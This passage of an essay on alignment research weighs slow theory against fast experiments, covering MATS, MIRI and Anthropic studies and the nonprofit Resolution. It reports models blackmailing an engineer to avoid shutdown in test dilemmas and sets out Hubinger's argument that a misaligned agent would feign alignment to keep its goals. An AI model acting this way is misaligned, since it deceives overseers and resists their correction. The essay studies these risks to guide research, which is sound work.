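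The claim about the pipeline looks wrong for MATS. According to figures posted in the comments, about 20% of the scholars in roughly its last four programs were undergraduates. In the same figures, student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Wentworth later explained that he wanted physicists mostly for their extensive knowledge of applied mathematics and less for their intelligence. He said people usually start making progress on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and using the same tools. He thinks people could learn most of this mathematics through self-study if they could stay motivated. The commenter who blamed the companies' demand for engineers was less convinced, having met extremely smart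 people who could make progress on hard problems but hadn't thought much about which solutions would help.

Another commenter asked whether anyone had checked how physicists respond when they encounter the core problems. A funder could support a group of physicists for two years, alongside mathematicians and machine-learning researchers of similar standing. Judges could then assess the work without knowing who wrote it, though they would still have to agree on what counts as progress.

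Some physicists are willing to do this work. A doctoral student in field theory commented under the post that they would happily work as an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions. Their only lead was applying to MATS, which they feared would mean streetlighting. This student, at least, had trouble finding a theoretical job, which a recruiting drive wouldn't have fixed.

### Years of confusion

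A commenter named aysja, who disagreed with Wentworth about whom to recruit, made the most direct case for slowness. In aysja's view, a field without settled concepts needs people who can invent new ones, move between details and large structures, and judge for themselves what makes sense. Above all, it needs people willing to stay confused. Darwin and Einstein both went for years without publishable results on their main question, and Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to a theory.

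The examples show that great work can take this long, but not how often long confusion leads to anything. Estimating that would require counting the people who stayed confused for ten years and found nothing, and few of them are remembered. One sceptical reply was that the only people who seemed to be making progress this way were also visibly very smart. Another was that funders have no obvious way to choose whom to support if good work can go years without visible progress.

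Darwin and Einstein were also less isolated than they are in the story. Another commenter noted that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500, though nobody in the thread knew how many were about science. Both also published on other subjects while developing their main ideas. Darwin had a private income and Einstein had a job at the Swiss patent office, so neither depended on a funder who wanted early results on the main question.

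In advice to would-be theorists published in November 2025, Benson-Tilsen suggests a similar arrangement. The most important alignment problems tend to be hard for outsiders to recognise as important, so people who work on them should expect less funding, mentorship and collaboration. They can offset this by doing some more conventional work. Benson-Tilsen has suggested to about ten people that they get an ordinary job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and do more if it goes well, but doesn't know whether this has worked for any of them. A job in AI safety may be worse for this than an unrelated one, because people tend to adopt their employer's opinions.

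Benson-Tilsen also recommends a game in which researchers propose a complete plan for a safe AI and then look for the fundamental reason it can't work. They should break five plans, write one or two of their own, break those too, and do all this perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. Each attempt may be quick, even if the understanding takes years. A commenter in the earlier discussion of Wentworth's post said that good Iterators should be able to play this game too, and credited Wentworth with teaching it well at MATS.

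A reader of the advice saw a problem for experienced people from other fields. Nobody can tell at the start whether they will be good at this work, and many people who think they have big ideas don't. To prove themselves, newcomers would have to work their way up through much less abstract research, which would put many of them off. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem but had no solution to offer. The best test of someone's ability might be to pay them for one to four years of original investigation.

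Money need not be the main obstacle. Benson-Tilsen had earlier suggested that $30,000 a year would be enough for a newcomer to make a start, about what Anthropic budgets for two months of one fellow's computing. A defender of MATS in the same thread also wanted some of its scholars to have one or two years of funding without a six-month grant deadline. The bigger problem is that some people would spend those years and find nothing, although Benson-Tilsen thinks most would notice fairly quickly that they were getting nowhere and leave.

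## The case for fast experiments and the record of employers who hire for theory

Someone who has spent three years confused about a question can't easily tell whether the answer is close or the question was bad from the start. People who favour fast experiments see this as the main danger of slow conceptual work. Errors in a long chain of reasoning build on one another, and a researcher with no result to check against may never notice. Experiments also turn up things nobody had thought to argue about. And if superintelligence is only a few years away, the field has time for many short experiments, but one long project that fails could use up most of the time left.

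Both sides can find support in the history of biology. Thomas Kwa, who spent a year doing theory at MIRI, relays one account of it in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue he wrote with Bird Concept and Raemon (both online names). In that account, many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to work out the basic mechanisms of life from first principles. John von Neumann reasoned that organisms must pass on hereditary information digitally so that they can correct errors, but he got no further. Crick, Franklin and Watson found the structure of DNA using crystallography data.

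In a reply, aysja pointed out that Erwin Schrödinger argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal", stable enough to preserve information and irregular enough to hold a lot of it. The discoverers of DNA's structure credited Schrödinger with guiding their search. Kwa was partly persuaded, and suggested that physics and biology needed theory most in their early years and experiments most later. If so, the disagreement is about how mature alignment research is, and the history of DNA isn't evidence about that.

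### What fast experiments found

Anthropic's recent work on misbehaving models is a better test. In 2025 the company reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this and carry over to new situations. They first tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation, but it barely helped. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests and the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

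| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and had only a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in it never faces a temptation of its own. Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of software tools to safety training that consisted of ordinary chats. The model then misbehaved substantially less in the dilemmas, even though it had no use for the tools.

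Nobody would have derived these numbers from theory alone. The team used a quick training method for most of the experiments, and considers trying many variants of the data to be one of the most important parts of the work.

Quick feedback could also have misled Kutasov and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. A team that looked only at the blackmail test would have declared success. The researchers avoided this mistake because they treated the blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem and ran separate audits.

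They also relied heavily on conceptual work. To make the advice data, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Experiments showed that teaching the constitution works, but they couldn't determine what it should contain. One co-author, Amanda Askell, is a philosopher.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less positive, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training generalised badly, and they ran most of their experiments on two older models. Anthropic has found some methods that generalise well in tests,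 but it can't yet reliably predict which methods will.

Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier change at Google DeepMind, where the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress empirically. Lindsey's main reason is that Anthropic needs interpretability now, to investigate misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. That is a good reason to change course, but it isn't evidence that the longer project would have failed. Time pressure seems to be discouraging slow experimental work too, so theorists who work slowly may have more in common with some experimenters than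 either group thinks.

### Where the feedback runs out

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem, because people can still check what the models do. If a person can read a record of a model's actions and see what went wrong, researchers can fix it and try again. They can't do this once a model does things too complex for people to understand.

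At the start of 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways a model might come to behave well for the wrong reasons, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

- Training a model to predict text might by itself produce a misaligned agent. Hubinger put this at 5–10%, and by late 2025 had lowered it to 1–5%.
- Later training might accidentally bring out a misaligned persona, or character, that the model had learned to imitate (10–15%). This had already happened, but the personas were easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning.
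- Extensive training on long tasks in the real world might create agents with long-term goals of their own (20–25%). In November 2025 Hubinger thought this had barely been put to the test.

The third argument starts from the premise that companies will want AI that can, for example, run a business for years. Training for such work rewards gathering money and influence, and enough such training would produce an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals. An agent whose goals differed from its developers' would have reason to act aligned, so that nobody would change its goals before release. Once it did, training that rewards only results would not correct its goals, because the results would look fine.

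So good behaviour today is weak evidence about the third case, and it may be getting weaker each year as evidence about the second. Hubinger expected models to get better at hiding misalignment. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes the method that had made bad personas easy to catch less effective, though it isn't deception.

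Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike writes that when people can no longer understand what models do, using current methods will be more like trying to raise the score on a test whose contents nobody can inspect and whose results nobody quite believes. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard and have no clear right answer. It made little progress and doesn't really know why.

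Hubinger mostly calls for experiments that restore the lost feedback, rather than for more theorists. Researchers can build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate flaw, and practise detecting and removing the flaw when they already know what it is. They can also use interpretability to look for bad intentions that don't show in behaviour. But whether a deliberate flaw resembles one that would arise naturally is partly a conceptual question, and it becomes more important as researchers rely more on model organisms.

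### Automating the checkable work first

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, has a plan for getting conceptual research done without waiting decades for people to do it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people can judge it. They judge some work only by whether a number went up. In normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they can check claims with experiments or proofs. Conceptual research has neither, so people have to judge it by thinking about it, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way, for example in philosophy.

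He would therefore automate empirical alignment research first. Automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on tools for judging other research done by AI, such as methods for supervising systems more capable than people, studies of how models generalise, and ways to detect a model that is secretly working against its developers. With those tools, people might be able to trust AI with conceptual research as well.

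Part of the first step now works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose training methods and test them on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't trained for. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

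Eight hours is short for a research problem, and public benchmarks could already measure the ten failures. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and says the benchmarks quantify common failures. Even so, the result weakens the case for hiring people mainly to run well-defined experiments quickly. It fits the expectation among MATS's interviewees that Connectors would become more valuable.

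The main objection in the comments under Carlsmith's essay was that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and found some sources giving about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter's explanation was that the researchers who reported 1 millisecond had measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, and had wrongly assumed that it left by being reabsorbed. Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal that kind of mistake. A strict empiricist would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. If AI can't do this sort of conceptual thinking, it won't be much good at normal science either.

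Carlsmith agreed that all science involves conceptual thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can check its results, and experiments could probably check this result. Einstein's work on relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense, because it made testable predictions. The commenter then raised a harder problem. If an AI points out an idea missing from a paper, a person can usually verify it, but no one can check an AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this would be no worse in alignment than in research on making AI more capable, unless the AI was actively withholding ideas.

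He is probably too relaxed about that. A missing idea in capabilities research tends to show up as a disappointing number, whereas one in alignment might not show up until a dangerous model was already in use. Hubinger, who strongly supports automation, argues that people should keep working on the hard problems because otherwise nobody will know what to ask the AI for or how to judge its answers.

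Another commenter argued that experiments matter for institutions as well as for individuals. In biology, people with good judgement can gather evidence until they convince even the sceptics. Bad philosophical ideas can persist indefinitely, and the people who hold them can be promoted and hire others like themselves. An employer who hires for theory needs some protection against this, and publication counts won't provide it.

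### A year of theory at MIRI

MIRI gave Kwa's team a lot of freedom, but the work went badly. The team started with three people in September 2022 and later grew to about six, and Nate Soares of MIRI mentored it part-time. It set out to understand how an AI's abilities might suddenly outpace its alignment, and ended up studying idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Kwa said the team usually picked an angle, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after a few days to a few months. Kwa learned to think more concretely but was "pretty underwhelmed" with the output, and blamed a severe lack of feedback loops.

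Some of that came from the subject, but much came from how the project was run:

- Soares met the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting.
- Almost nobody on the team had more than a year and a half of research experience.
- Soares withheld most of his own detailed ideas, fearing that they could help people build more powerful AI, and the team shared little with outsiders for the same reason.

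The team did eventually talk to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. In one conversation, without an experiment, he raised enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier had they come up sooner.

Kwa's teammates remembered the year differently. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, recalled learning more in those months than at any other time, though he agreed that the project failed if the standard was solving any part of alignment. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction that he wouldn't have found without Soares. Peter Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, but he felt he had become much better at spotting why a proposal would fail.

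Gillen also gave an example of feedback within theory. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett noticed that the proposed agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix that, the agent had to model its own future planning, which led the team to rediscover why MIRI had worked on self-trust and on reasoning under logical uncertainty years before. Nothing in the process was new to the field, but each version failed on a worked example and the next one was better.

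One inexperienced team with a distant mentor can't show that patient theory fails. HHMI's scientists already had strong records and still took four or five years to pull ahead. The project does show that time and freedom aren't enough, and that theorists need frequent criticism at least as much as experimenters do. By September 2023, as far as Kwa knew, MIRI was no longer hiring for this kind of theory. Kwa planned to move to a field that offered better feedback, either interpretability or AI control, which aims to keep even misaligned AI from doing harm.

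### Philosophers inside the AI companies

The companies that advertise for fast experimenters also employ some conceptual thinkers. The philosophy news site Daily Nous names four philosophers at Anthropic, including Askell and Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, where it thinks there are probably more (*Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)*). Anthropic seems to have hired more philosophers since then. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them" (University of York, *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI*, 2026).

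Job postings therefore understate the demand for philosophers. But Clark gave no figure, and a philosopher at an AI company may work on ethics, policy or a model's character, all very different from agent foundations. Askell's part in the Kutasov paper suggests that one way for philosophers to do conceptual work at these companies is to produce something that colleagues can train on and test.

### Resolution's bet on fast theory

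Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. It is the largest attempt to hire for theory. Resolution argues that the AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before training a superintelligence, that things will go well. It considers most of the companies' methods reactive, meaning they work but give little insight into when they will fail. It also thinks the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

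Resolution wants reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue where nobody can test. One would be a better scientific theory of how neural networks learn. Another would be a proof that, with enough training time and data, a given training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't aim to supply them. It plans to prove results under certain assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. A theorem used this way can guide the work but can't guarantee safety, as Resolution more or less admits when it says a further experiment could always add confidence. It also knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so it wants to try many at once.

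The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Resolution says the whole process took six weeks from the first conversation. A grant this large weakens the complaint that nobody will fund theory, though one funder backing well-known researchers doesn't mean that many would back unknown ones.

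Resolution promises a "fast, tight-feedback version" of alignment theory, in which AI does much of the mathematics and experimentation and people judge what is worth doing. It invites applications from any theorist "who agrees with the need to move quickly on alignment". Its founders worry that if separate groups share ideas only every six months, they will get very few rounds of exchange before superintelligence arrives. They also think theory can speed up research, because a proof can rule out a bad direction that would otherwise take many experiments to test. They aren't confident that automation will work in time, partly because AI makes mistakes that are hard to catch in work that depends on research taste.

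Resolution's September 2026 advertisement for philosophers, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, is very different from Anthropic's postings. The topics include what honesty means for a model, what moral competence would consist of, and which conceptual work, if any, people should leave to AI. Some projects will be mainly conceptual. Candidates need a relevant PhD or a record of rigorous research, and should be able to find important questions even where the criteria for success are unclear. The ability to run experiments is a bonus, and programming is not required. Most strong researchers would start at $236,000 or $346,000 a year, and the top grade pays $930,000.

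A philosopher who can't code could get this job at Resolution, but not the one in Anthropic's alignment posting. However, Resolution's selection process includes a timed test, and it doesn't promise anyone years without results. It also doesn't plan to hire people early in their careers who need substantial mentoring. Resolution acknowledges that it may reduce their opportunities by competing for experienced researchers who might otherwise found new groups or supervise newcomers. It says it would like ideas for postdoc-like positions where younger researchers could pursue their own agendas, but so far it is leaving those positions to other organisations.
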